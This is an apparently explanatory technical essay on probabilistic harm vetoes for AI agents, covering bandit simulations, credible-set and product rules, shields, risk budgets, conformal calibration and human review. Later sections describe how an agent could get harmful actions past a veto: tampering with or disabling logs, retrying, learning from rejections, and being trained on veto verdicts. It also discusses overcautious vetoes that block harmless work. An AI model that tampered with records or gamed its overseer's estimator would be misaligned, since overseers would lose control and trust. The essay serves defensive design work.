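Bengio and colleagues tested the estimates in a small simulation based on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, without knowing how much reward each one gives. There are ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see. A hidden list specifies which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each actual reward varies around that average with a standard deviation of one.

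Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory, and all start with the same prior. The agent computes the exact posterior after every reward and picks arms at random, favouring those with a higher expected reward.

If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. Arms with higher average rewards are therefore more likely to cause an explosion, which imitates situations where profit conflicts with safety. E is the expected average reward of the best of the ten arms, about 4.1. Pulling an arm with that average makes the bandit explode half the time, while pulling an arm that averages 2 does so just under 2% of the time.

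An episode lasts up to 25 steps. Before each step, a guardrail removes every arm whose estimated chance of exploding is above C. If no arm remains, the episode ends. The experiment compares guardrails that use the average, the product rule and the credible-set rule, along with a "cheating" guardrail that knows the true theory. The results below are from 10,000 episodes.

| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
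|---|---|---|
| True theory ("cheating") | Almost none at small C, many at C = 10% | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average | None at small C, frequent at larger C | Generally lower than with the true theory |
| Credible set, α near 1 | Frequent | Rises with α, until early deaths start to reduce it at C = 10% |
| Credible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, even at larger C |
| Product rule | Few | Low |

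Some agents that knew the true theory still died when the threshold was C = 10%. An agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of dying, so the threshold caused those deaths rather than errors in the estimate.

For middling values of α, the credible-set rule performed much like the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward and sometimes the reverse, so it was no clear improvement on the simpler method. The guarantee also doesn't apply at those values. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so limiting the guarantee's chance of failure to 5% requires α to be below 0.00005, where the guardrail rejected almost everything.

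The guardrail was so cautious because, when α is below 1/1,024, the credible set initially contains every theory, including the one in which all ten features add to the reward. Under that theory, an arm with three features has a 13% chance of exploding, so at C = 10% the guardrail can permit only arms with at most two. In about 57% of episodes, none of the ten arms has two or fewer features, so the episode ends before the first step. Averaging over the theories permits arms with up to four features, and about 99% of episodes have at least one of those.

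The product rule was about as cautious as the credible-set rule with a small α. Its guarantee did not apply either, because the agent's choices change as it learns, so the data are not i.i.d. Different lists can also amount to the same theory, for instance when they differ only in a feature no arm has.

### Estimates that are right on average and wrong on dangerous actions

Another test measured how often the credible-set estimate was at least as high as the true risk. The agent picked arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes, and neither rejections nor explosions ended an episode early.

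The estimate is guaranteed to be high enough at least 1 − α/(prior of the true theory) of the time. With a prior of 1/1,024, this lower bound is 50% at α = 1/2,048, and there is no guarantee once α reaches 1/1,024. In the simulation, the estimates were high enough much more often than this, even at large α, so by this measure the credible set appears to work well far beyond its guarantee.

But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the rule usually underestimated the risk when α was large. The good overall figure came from less dangerous arms, whose risk the rule overestimated. A likely reason is that the few theories in the set gave most arms an intermediate risk, which is too high for safe arms and too low for dangerous ones.

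A veto can do well on a test overall and still underestimate the harm of most dangerous actions. If 95 of 100 actions are nearly harmless and the veto overestimates the harm of all of them, it can underestimate four of the five dangerous ones and its estimates will still be high enough 96% of the time. A test should report results for the harmful actions separately, because those are the ones the veto exists to stop.

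The simulation shows how the rules behave under ideal conditions. It has only 1,024 theories, the true theory is always among them, and the computer can calculate every posterior exactly. None of these conditions holds for an agent working on a real server.

### The assumptions behind the bounds

The most important assumption is that the true theory has a prior probability above zero. Bengio and colleagues illustrate what can happen otherwise with a fair coin, where the only theories given any prior probability are that it lands heads with probability p or with probability 1 − p. Each head favours one theory and each tail favours the other by the same amount, so the posterior keeps shifting between them and never converges.

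The odds between the two wrong theories also swing widely. If p is 70%, the difference between heads and tails after 10,000 tosses is typically about 100, which favors one of the theories by roughly 10³⁷ to one. Later the odds favor the other theory by a similar amount. If an action is safe under one theory and dangerous under the other, a veto would allow it for a long time while the first theory has nearly all the probability, then reject it once the second does, even though the coin has not changed.

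*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, builds its objection on this assumption. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that the only way to check whether the true theory is included is to check that the system models the world well enough to recognize harm. That is the problem the guarantee was supposed to solve, so the argument is circular. The critique adds that if the assumption fails, nothing remains of the bound, not even in a weaker form. (LessWrong's automated filter rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, so it has no standing as a source beyond the argument itself.)

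The circularity is a real problem, but a veto can still offer some protection without the true theory. It avoids a false pass if even one theory in the credible set puts the risk of the proposed action above C. That theory can be wrong about other things, such as the cause of the danger. If it predicts harm from a faulty disk when the real danger is a program writing to the files, the veto still correctly blocks the compression. Without the true theory, though, there is no proof that the set will always contain such a theory.

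Bengio and colleagues note that if the true theory is missing and the data are i.i.d., the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. These theories predict the data best overall, but they may not be the best at predicting harm. A theory can predict thousands of ordinary observations better than the others do and still be badly wrong about the one action in a thousand that loses data.

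The proofs also require the theories to be countable, which means one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. If a theory can give a disk any failure rate between 0 and 1, there are too many theories to number, and under the usual smooth prior each exact rate has a probability of zero. Then δ × prior is zero, and no positive α is small enough. A builder can restrict the rates to a grid of 1,000 values, but the true rate probably won't be on it. A finer grid gets closer to the true rate but lowers the prior of each value, which requires a smaller α. Results for smooth families of theories with i.i.d. data show that the posterior concentrates near the true value, but not that it gives that exact value any weight.

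Bengio writes in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that, with enough computing power, learned estimates can converge to the true posterior without requiring unlimited data. He sees this as an advantage over systems that become more dangerous as they become more powerful. But even with an accurate posterior, the product rule's guarantee requires enough data to get past the unknown N.

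The credible-set rule doesn't need to reach N, but it is harder to compute. An average can be accurate even if the predictor has missed many unlikely theories, whereas the credible-set estimate may depend on one of them. If a search through possible theories finds idle and reader but misses writer, the estimate for compressing falls from 60% to 5%. Stopping the search early can lower the highest estimate but never raise it, so it can only make the veto more lenient.

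Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to propose cautious but plausible theories, and working with partial explanations instead of complete theories. They compare these explanations to the stories people tell about what could go wrong before taking a risk. For example, the explanation "a program may be writing to this file" is enough to check the danger of compressing the file, without a theory of everything else on the server. They describe both ideas, and correcting for a learned predictor's errors, as open problems.

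### Why the later design returns to the average

In the 2026 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues base the veto on the posterior average of harm, measured in log-odds, instead of the highest harm in a credible set. This is easier to build, since a network can learn to output the average directly, but the guarantee for the credible set does not apply to the newer design.

As in the theorem about dangerous predictors, the predictor is judged against the posterior rather than the true probabilities. A predictor that returns 1.69% for compressing therefore meets the standard, even if a program is actually writing to the files.

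The newer design includes a margin for the predictor's errors. If engineers know that the predictor is nearly always within 0.5 percentage points of the posterior average, they can allow only actions with an estimate below 1.5%. This margin would block the compression, but only because 1.69% is close to the threshold. If the estimate were 1%, the action would pass even if most of that 1% came from a theory under which disaster was almost certain.

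A builder could combine the credible set with the 2026 rule, which compares acting with doing nothing. The comparison has to be made separately within each theory. Suppose that under the writer theory, the risk is 0.1% for waiting and 60% for compressing, while under a failing-disk theory it is 60% for both. The highest risk in the set is then 60% for both actions, so subtracting one maximum from the other would suggest that compressing adds no danger. But under the writer theory, compressing raises the log-odds of harm by 7.3. Taking the largest increase under any one theory keeps the guarantee, because the true theory is one of those compared.

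### Harm that nobody records

Some theories make the same predictions about the data but different predictions about harm. Bengio and colleagues describe two such theories. In the *harm theory*, H is true when harm has occurred. In the *record theory*, H is true when a record shows that harm has occurred. As long as every record is correct, both theories predict the same records, so the data cannot favour one over the other. If their priors are equal, their posteriors stay equal no matter how many correct records are added.

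The difference matters when an agent can tamper with the records. Suppose the agent proposes to delete customer files and switch off the log that would show the loss. The risk is 0.1% under the record theory, because no loss will appear in the log, and 95% under the harm theory. The record theory may well have the higher prior, because it describes the data directly and needs no separate account of what counts as harm. If the posteriors are 99% for the record theory and 1% for the harm theory, the average risk is 1.05%, which is below the threshold C = 2%, so the proposal passes.

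A credible set with α = 0.005 contains both theories, so the estimate is 95% and the veto rejects the proposal. In general, as α approaches zero, the probability that both theories stay in the set as long as the records remain correct approaches 1. If tampering counts as harmful under the harm theory, a cautious veto can therefore block the first attempt without identifying which theory is right.

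This protection ends after the first failure. Suppose the agent tampers with the log, and files are lost without a record. The clean log had a 1% chance under the harm theory and a 99% chance under the record theory. If the two theories were equally likely before, the harm theory now has a probability of 1%. At α = 0.05 it drops out of the credible set, and the harm estimate used for the veto no longer includes any danger from switching off the log.

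Ville's inequality does not prevent this. Its guarantee applies to the theory that generates the data, and once the records can be wrong, that is the record theory. The failure can also be accidental. If customers lost files before the veto was installed and never reported it, the clean records from that time already count against the harm theory.

The 2026 design reduces the problem by treating most statements only as evidence that somebody made them. But it treats program outputs, including logs, as facts. Before using a log as a record of harm, builders would have to make sure the agent cannot edit it, switch it off or control the program that writes it. They could also compare the log with a source outside the agent's reach, such as a backup on another machine, so that they would notice a missing file even if the log showed no deletion.

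## Setting the threshold

Past records of harm can also help a builder choose the threshold C. The choice can instead start from costs, the risk of the safest available action, or the total risk that people are willing to accept. The 2% used so far was only an example.

### Weighing harm against gain

The simplest rule rejects an action when its probability of harm times the loss exceeds the gain. The gain here is what the action achieves beyond the fallback. Suppose compressing the files is worth $50 more than waiting, and losing data would cost $2,500. The action then breaks even at

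C = gain / loss = 50 / 2,500 = 2%

At a risk of 1.69%, compressing has an expected loss of about $42, so it passes.

Under this rule, C differs from action to action. If freeing the disk prevents an outage that would cost $5,000, the limit is 200%, so the rule would allow the action even if it were certain to lose data. That may be the right decision if the figures are right, but whoever estimates the gain also sets the threshold. A proposer that reports its own gains could raise C by exaggerating them, so the estimate has to come from another source.

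The rule also requires putting a dollar value on the harm. With a loss of $10 billion and a gain of $50, C is one in 200 million, and no trained predictor is likely to be that precise. Adding up gains and losses makes sense only for harms that a company can absorb repeatedly, because a harm that ends the whole activity also wipes out all later gains.

### Comparing with the safest available action

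Another approach comes from reinforcement learning, where researchers call a veto around a learning agent a *shield*. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, allow an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest available action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. The risk of an action is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. With δ = 1, only the safest actions pass. With δ = 0.5, an action may have up to twice the lowest risk, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. (The paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on the increase in risk, but the formal definition uses this ratio.)

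Jansen and colleagues chose a relative limit because in some situations every action is risky, but one is much safer than the others. In the earlier car example, braking has the lowest risk, a 10% chance of a crash. With δ = 0.5, the limit is 20% and only braking passes, whereas the excess log-odds rule also allowed swerving. The shield also never blocks every action, since the safest one always passes.

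However, the limit loosens as the situation gets worse. If a failing disk has at least a 30% chance of losing data whatever the agent does, δ = 0.5 allows actions with a risk of up to 60%. If one action has no risk, the shield blocks every action that has any risk.

The rule also requires finding the safest action. Jansen and colleagues calculate it exactly from a model of the environment, such as the Pac-Man maze. An agent that writes code has no complete list of actions, so its builder would have to compare each proposal with a few prepared defaults.

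Even with a perfect model, this kind of shield doesn't limit the total risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent faces two optional risks of 10% each, then an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of the task. Taking the first optional risk raises the total from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so the shield allows it at δ = 0.5. At the second step, the shield again compares 19% with 10% and allows the action, because it counts only the risk ahead and not the risk already taken. An agent that takes both optional risks has a total risk of 27.1%, and with twenty optional risks the total would reach 89%.

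### How small risks add up

If n independent actions each have a probability p of causing harm, the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Risk per action | Actions | Chance of at least one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 93% |
| 2% | 100 | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 1% |

The first row is the case Bengio and colleagues calculated for the exploding bandit. The last row shows that keeping the total risk at 1% over 1,000 actions requires a limit of about 0.001% per action.

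To verify directly, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.001%, a builder needs about 300,000 independent trials without a single harm. If one harm occurs, the number rises to about 474,000. Testing whole deployments takes just as many actions, because showing that the total risk is below 1% requires about 300 harmless runs of 1,000 actions each.

The table assumes that the risks are independent. Suppose instead that the only risk in deleting files is a 2% chance that the backup is broken. The chance that 100 deletions cause any loss is then 2% instead of 87%, although all 100 would lose data if any did. Whether or not the risks are independent, the chance of at least one harm is never more than their sum. A builder who adds up the risks may therefore be too cautious, but never too lenient, provided the estimates are right.

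### Spending a risk budget

Setting the same risk limit for every action wastes most of a risk budget, because most actions are nearly harmless. Suppose an agent has a total risk budget of 1% for 1,000 actions, and 990 of them only read files, with a risk of one in a million each. Together these use about 0.1%. The remaining 0.9% would cover ten riskier actions at 0.09% each, but a limit of 0.001% per action would block all ten.

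A running budget limits the total risk across actions. Before each action, the system rejects it if its estimated risk exceeds what is left of the budget, and otherwise subtracts that risk and lets the action run. If no estimate is too low, the expected number of harms is at most the original budget, and so is the chance of at least one harm. This holds even if the agent chooses later actions in response to earlier ones.

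*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a similar check to language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Before each step, the system estimates the tail risk, meaning the risk of unusually bad outcomes, and compares it with the remaining budget. If the risk is below the budget, the step runs. If the risk equals the budget, the step runs and the task then stops. If the risk exceeds the budget, the system draws another action and checks that one.

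An agent can use up its risk budget at a bad moment, for example when it has moved half the files and neither half is usable alone. Heck and colleagues deal with this by setting aside the unavoidable risk at the start. If the total limit is 20% and even the safest course has a 10% risk, the agent can use only the other 10%, and once that is gone it can still take the safest action.

A builder might try to fit more actions under the limit on total risk by weighting each action's risk by how likely the agent was to face that choice. Suppose the limit is 50%, and a coin toss decides whether the agent works on disk A or disk B. On either disk it can do nothing, which is safe, or wipe the disk, which is certain to cause harm. An agent that would wipe only one of the disks, whether A or B, causes harm half the time and meets the limit. An agent that would wipe whichever disk it was given always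 causes harm, which exceeds the limit.

A veto that checks one run can't distinguish these agents. If the coin picks A and the agent tries to wipe it, the run doesn't show what the agent would have done with B. If the veto allows both wipes, the third agent causes harm every time, and if it blocks the wipe on either disk, it interferes with an agent that met the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 100%, in some situations no veto can both keep every agent within the limit and leave alone every agent that already meets it.

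The *optimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have behaved safely in the situations that did not arise. It counts wiping disk A as a 50% risk, since there was only a 50% chance of getting that disk, and therefore allows both wipes. The *pessimistic* shield assumes that the agent would have acted as dangerously as possible with the other disk, and blocks both. In the paper's experiments, the optimistic shield blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, while the pessimistic one permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. A running budget that counts the full risk of each wipe also blocks both, so it is safe but stricter than necessary.

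People can do better by deciding in advance which risks to accept, such as wiping A but never B. Heck and colleagues build such a shield from logs of past runs. They add logged decisions to the permitted list one at a time, as long as the worst behaviour the list permits still meets the total limit. The list can safely grow between runs, but not during one. If it grew during a run in the coin example, the veto would add "wipe A" whenever A came up and "wipe B" whenever B came up. Each resulting list would meet the limit, but the agent would cause harm every time.

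These guarantees require a correct model of the environment. When a trained predictor supplies the risks, the total is only as accurate as the predictor's estimates. If those estimates are all too low by a factor of three, a budget of 1% allows an actual risk of 3%.

### The limit for a whole deployment

The 2026 Scientist AI paper limits total risk with A_safe, a cap on how much a whole deployment may raise the log-odds of H. If the chance of H is 0.1% when the system always abstains, then A_safe = 1 allows a total chance of about 0.27%.

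Bengio and colleagues state that meeting the limit θ for each release doesn't ensure that the deployment meets A_safe, even if the predictor matches the posterior exactly. To connect the two limits, a builder has to show how the effects of individual releases combine.

If the effects added up, one could set θ to A_safe divided by the number of releases. With A_safe = 1 and 1,000 releases, θ would be 0.001, which allows a release to raise the probability of H from 0.1% to about 0.1001%. Few predictors could measure such a small difference.

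But effects can also combine in ways that individual checks miss. Suppose a company keeps two copies of an archive on two machines, each with its own agent and veto. Deleting either copy adds no risk as long as the other exists, so both vetoes allow the deletions and the archive is lost. A single veto that checked the deletions in sequence would block the second, provided its context included the first. In the paper's design, the history of earlier queries is an optional part of the context.

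*DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, keeps a running representation of what the agent has done. It produces one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. The second score could catch one agent that deleted both copies, but if two agents deleted one copy each, their vetoes would need a shared record to catch it.

Bengio and colleagues mention budgets that reset with each episode, but the limit on risk then covers only one episode at a time. For example, a budget of 1% per day allows a 97% chance of at least one harm over a year. Lowering A_safe makes more predictors count as dangerous, which may weaken the theorem's limit on the chance of training one.

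### Calibrating on past cases

The methods so far take the predictor's probabilities at face value. *Conformal risk control* uses labelled past cases to set the threshold, and it works even if the scores are badly calibrated. Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, apply it to agents that operate a phone. A trained model gives each proposed tap, swipe or text entry a risk score between 0 and 1. People choose a target rate r, and the method picks the highest threshold for which

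(harmful past steps at or below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ r

where n is the number of labelled steps. With 999 steps and r = 1%, at most nine harmful steps may pass.

The added 1 counts the next step, whose label is still unknown, as harmful and allowed. If the next step is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, there is at most a 1% chance that it is one of the harmful steps that are allowed, since there are at most ten of them. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that this guarantee averages over the labelled data as well as the new case. A particular set of 999 steps can therefore lead to a threshold that is too high.

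The guarantee is also weaker than it appears. Feng and colleagues write that a target of 1% keeps the share of harmful autonomous actions at or below 1%, but their formula divides the number of harmful steps that pass the veto by the number of all proposed steps, including those the veto blocks. If only one proposal in five passes, up to 5% of the executed steps could be harmful.

A more serious problem arises when harm is rare. If one proposal in 10,000 is harmful, a system that allows everything already meets a target of 1%. The target has to be well below the proposer's own rate of harm to have any effect, and a target that low requires a lot of data. Because of the added 1, a target of 0.001% requires at least 99,999 labelled steps, even if no harmful step passes.

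The method assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that any order of the old and new cases is equally likely. This assumption fails when the proposer changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), a paper on automatic controllers, notes that a threshold calibrated under one policy is not directly valid for the next, and corrects for this with an offset based on how much the two policies can differ. For an AI agent, an ordinary software update could make the threshold invalid even if the veto itself has not changed.

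Feng and colleagues correct for some changes by giving past steps different weights. If a banking app accounts for 10% of the labelled steps but 30% of actual use, each of its steps counts three times. This helps when the agent works in different apps than before, but not when it starts to behave differently within the same app.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) address changes in behaviour. They warn against estimating the risk of several new policies and deploying the boldest one that looks safe, because this favours policies whose risk has been underestimated. Instead, they start from a policy known to be safe and use its data to limit how many times more likely the new policy can make any action. This method resembles a quantilizer, with the factor chosen from data instead of by hand.

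In tests on designing biological molecules, moderate risk control sometimes improved the results because the system wasted fewer attempts on infeasible designs. But the method can't approve an action that the safe policy never takes, and it assumes the environment stays the same.

Conformal risk control also assumes that the most cautious setting always meets the target, as *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains. For a veto, that setting blocks everything, so the method fails in cases like the car approaching an obstacle, where doing nothing causes the harm.

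### What false rejections cost

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and a veto catches 99% of the harmful actions but also rejects 1% of the harmless ones. Over a million actions, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful actions, along with 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Rejected | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 rejections are correct, or about 1 in 100. If 1 action in 100 were harmful, half of the same veto's rejections would be correct. When the proposer suggests fewer harmful actions, a smaller share of the rejections are correct, even though the veto has not changed.

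A veto can be useful even if most of its rejections are wrong. In this example it prevents one harm for every 101 unnecessary rejections, which is worthwhile if the harm is the loss of an archive and each unnecessary rejection wastes a minute. False rejections are a bigger problem in long tasks. If the veto ends a task at the first rejection, it will stop about 40% of harmless tasks with 50 steps.

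The share of correct rejections could also show whether the predictor is too pessimistic, but nobody can measure this share from ordinary use because rejected actions never run. If the estimates are calibrated and C is 2%, more than 2% of the rejected actions would have caused harm. A share of 1% would therefore show that the estimates are too high.

### Why excessive caution persists

The missing outcomes also keep the predictor from learning that an action is safe. Suppose that under one theory, with a posterior of 5%, compressing a certain folder has a 60% chance of losing data, and under every other theory it is harmless. The average risk is 3%, so a veto at C = 2% blocks the compression. If someone compressed the folder once without losing data, the posterior of that theory would fall to about 2.1% and the average risk to 1.2%, so the action would pass. But the veto prevents that attempt,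 so the estimate stays at 3%.

Underestimates of risk tend to get corrected, because the action runs, harm sometimes follows, and the estimate rises if somebody records the harm. False alarms can therefore remain long after experience has corrected many of the false passes.

The credible-set rule makes this worse because it keeps a theory until its posterior is very low. At α = 0.00005, about the value the bandit's guarantee required, the pessimistic theory would leave the set only after eight harmless compressions. The bandit's most cautious guardrails often ended the episode before the agent could collect any such evidence.

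One way to get the missing outcomes is to run rejected actions on a copy of the server, where a loss does no damage. This works for file operations but not for sending an email or making a payment. People can also label actions without running them, as they did for the test set of 150 harmful and 150 harmless phone tasks that Feng and colleagues released. These labels record what people expect to be harmful, so they include any mistakes people tend to make.

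A builder could also use some of the risk budget to try rejected actions. In the example, one attempt has an estimated risk of 3%, which may be acceptable for a folder that someone could recreate, but not when the budget for the whole deployment is 1%.

### Learning from a mentor

Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might reduce overcaution. The idea comes from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), which describes an idealized agent. The agent gathers the most probable models of the world until they cover a fixed share of its posterior, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest.

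This agent would avoid almost anything new, so a mentor sometimes acts in its place. At each step, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculates the value the mentor would achieve. The mentor chooses the action if that value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

The agent updates its risk estimate based on what happens next. In the folder example, if an administrator compressed the folder by hand without losing data, the estimated risk would fall from 3% to 1.2%, and the veto would then allow the agent to do the same.

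If the predictor considers who performed an action, no number of demonstrations by administrators would rule out the theory that compressing is safe for them but dangerous for the agent. This problem doesn't arise in Cohen and Hutter's setup, because the mentor's action enters the history exactly as if the agent had chosen it.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that, with high probability, a sufficiently pessimistic agent never causes certain kinds of event unless the mentor has caused one first. The designers don't need to know in advance which events to worry about, but those events must belong to a class the designers chose when setting up the agent's models.

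That makes the result attractive for harms that nobody thought to include in H, but it protects only against unprecedented events, so it no longer covers a harm once the mentor has caused it. Useful actions that the mentor never tries may stay blocked indefinitely. The proofs also assume that the true model of the world is among those considered. Nobody could run the agent as described, because the calculation is intractable, and the performance results hold in the limit, without indicating how many demonstrations the agent would need.

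### Margins and human review

A margin for estimation error makes the veto stricter, which is the opposite of a mentor's effect. The earlier margin of 0.5 percentage points cannot be used with a limit of 0.001% per action, because the threshold would be negative and no action could pass. To use such a limit, a builder would need errors well below 0.001 percentage points, or a margin expressed as a factor. If the estimates are nearly always within a factor of three of the true probability, the threshold becomes about 0.0003%.

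Human review can make both kinds of mistake less common if the system uses two thresholds. The system runs actions whose predicted risk is below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person to decide. The right thresholds depend on the costs. With the earlier gain of $50 and loss of $2,500, if a review costs $5 and the reviewer is always right, review is the best choice for risks between about 0.2% and 90%. If a review costs $30, that range shrinks to 1.2% to 40%.

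Reviewer mistakes change the upper threshold most. If the $5 reviewer approves one in five harmful actions, asking is worthwhile only up to a risk of about 8%, instead of 90%. Above that, the system should reject the action without asking, because the harm the reviewer would let through outweighs the benefit of saving harmless actions.

Reviews also provide some of the missing information about rejected actions. If a person approves a borderline compression and no data are lost, the predictor gains evidence that automatic rejection would have prevented it from getting. Reviewers are less useful when the danger comes from a sequence of steps. Cohen and Hutter point out that a person may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence when an agent proposes it, even though they would never carry out such a sequence themselves. In those cases, the person's demonstration is more trustworthy than their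 approval.

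## How a proposing system can arrive at harmful actions that pass

Thresholds, risk budgets and human review all become less reliable when the proposals change. A proposer can try again after a rejection, learn from it, or be trained with a reward that depends on the veto's verdicts. It can also take several steps to do what the veto would have blocked as a single action.

A proposer can arrive at harmful actions that pass without intending to harm or deceive anyone. A harmful action can complete a task only if the veto misses it, so a proposer that only tries to finish its tasks tends to keep whatever passes, including harmful actions the veto missed. In the 2025 version of their paper on harm bounds, Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that the proposing agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

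### Many attempts

Suppose the predictor's errors on harmful actions follow a normal distribution, and a harmful action passes only if the error is at least three standard deviations in its favour. Each harmful action then has a 0.135% chance of passing. By the earlier formula for independent risks, the chance that at least one passes is 0.7% in five attempts, 13% in 100 and 74% in 1,000.

However, attempts at the same task usually share some of the predictor's error. The table shows the effect of having part of the error's variance common to every attempt.

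| Variance common to all attempts | 5 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 74% |
| Half | 0.6% | 17% |
| Nine tenths | 0.3% | 2% |
| All | 0.135% | 0.135% |

Shared errors make retries less dangerous, but they make a failure harder to contain. In the last row, the predictor is wrong about roughly one kind of harmful action in 740, and it then passes every version of that action. The chance of a false pass therefore depends on how many different kinds of action the proposer tries. If 1,000 attempts consist of 50 versions each of 20 kinds, and all versions of a kind share the same error, that chance is 2.7%.

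A proposing system might get a rejected action past the veto by submitting it again. The predictor in the Scientist AI design can average over a small random sample of explanations, so its estimate for the same action may vary a little between queries. The veto can prevent repeated attempts from succeeding this way by storing the predictor's first estimate and reusing it whenever the same action comes back in the same situation.

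Limiting each agent's retries doesn't limit the total across all agents. If 1,000 agents each make five harmful proposals, the expected number of false passes is about seven.

### Why a late pass deserves less trust

Most proposers also suggest harmless actions, and the first one that passes ends the task. Retries are most dangerous when that doesn't happen soon.

Suppose 900 out of 1,000 tasks are easy. On each attempt at an easy task, the agent has a 50% chance of proposing a harmless action that passes, and it never proposes a harmful one. The other 100 tasks have no harmless solution, so every proposal is harmful, and 0.135% of these proposals pass.

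| Attempt | Harmless passes | Harmful passes | Harmful share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 450 | 0.135 | 0.03% |
| 5th | 28 | 0.134 | 0.5% |
| 10th | 0.88 | 0.133 | 13% |
| 15th | 0.03 | 0.132 | 83% |

The veto is equally accurate on every attempt. But the easy tasks finish early, so nearly all the later attempts are at tasks that can be completed only if the veto wrongly allows a harmful action.

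Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this effect in programming. They had language models write code until it passed a limited set of tests, then used a much larger set to find the wrong programs among those accepted. The share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of attempts because the tasks were mostly either very easy or very hard. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared, even if the compute used was ignored. When the penalty was high enough, it was best to make no attempts. The share of wrong programs rose much more slowly for some models, which Stroebl and colleagues could not explain.

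They also found that programs from weaker models were more often wrong even after passing the same tests. A veto's false-pass rate may likewise depend on the system that proposes the actions.

This experiment applies to a veto better than most, because the tests accept or reject each program and the models did not learn from earlier failures. However, a wrong program is not necessarily harmful. The tests also never rejected a correct program, whereas a veto rejects some harmless actions, so an agent needs more attempts to finish easy tasks.

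A builder can use the same reasoning to limit retries. With the earlier gain of $50 and loss of $2,500, another attempt is worthwhile only if it produces more than 50 harmless passes for each harmful one. In the example, this is true through the seventh attempt. Stopping there leaves only about seven of the 900 easy tasks unfinished.

### Learning from rejections

An agent that can see that its action was rejected will usually propose a different one. It can do this without any information about the predictor, by treating the rejection like any other error message.

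Many revised proposals are safer, but some pass because they lower the predictor's estimate of harm without lowering the actual risk. Suppose every proposal is harmful and each rejection makes the next one 20% more likely to pass. The chance that at least one passes is then 1.0% after five attempts and 23% after 20, compared with 0.7% and 2.7% if rejections didn't change the chance of passing.

Learning also weakens the protection that shared errors give. An agent gains nothing by repeating a kind of harmful action that the predictor judges correctly. Rejections push it towards other kinds, and if it reaches one that the predictor misjudges, every version of that action may pass.

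How quickly a proposing agent finds a harmful action that passes depends on what the veto reveals. When only 0.135% of harmful proposals pass, a plain rejection gives the agent about 0.002 bits of information, because it was almost certain. A numerical estimate gives much more, because the agent can see which of two rejected proposals came closer to passing. It can then move steadily towards the threshold just by trying variations and keeping the ones that come closer.

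An agent that gets no feedback can't tell how to correct a harmless action that the veto blocked. One compromise is to describe the situation but withhold the estimate. "Another program is using this file" helps the agent find a safer action, while "2.3%, limit 2%" mostly helps it lower the estimate. Even with the first message, the agent may fix only the stated problem, so a limit on retries is still necessary.

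### Training with the verdict as a reward

An agent may forget what it learned from a rejection when the task ends, but training changes how it behaves on every later task. If the reward depends partly on whether an action passes the veto, training reinforces harmful actions that pass as well as harmless ones.

Engineers often subtract a penalty from the reward to keep the trained model close to the original. The penalty is a number β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the model's choices have moved. The policy with the highest reward after this penalty satisfies

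new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward / β)

Suppose one proposal in a million is a harmful action that passes, and it earns one point more than every other proposal. Under the best policy, its probability is 0.015% when the penalty weight β is 0.2, 2.2% when β is 0.1 and 99.8% when β is 0.05. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and it can reinforce an action only after the system has tried it. But once the system has found a harmful action that passes and scores highly, a modest reduction in β can turn that action from a rare proposal into the usual one.

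The verdict can affect the reward without anyone planning it. If an agent trains with the veto on and earns points for finished tasks, blocked actions earn nothing, so the only harmful actions that can earn points are those the veto wrongly allows. Fine-tuning a new version on records of successful tasks has a similar effect. Stroebl and colleagues raise this concern about reasoning models, whose developers often select training examples with imperfect checks. Consequence invariance doesn't prevent this, because it restricts how people train the predictor, not the proposer.

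### Early experiments with learned scores

The classic measurements come from experiments on *reward models*, which predict how much people will like an answer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against a small model's score, either by reinforcement learning or by picking the highest-scoring of up to 60,000 answers.

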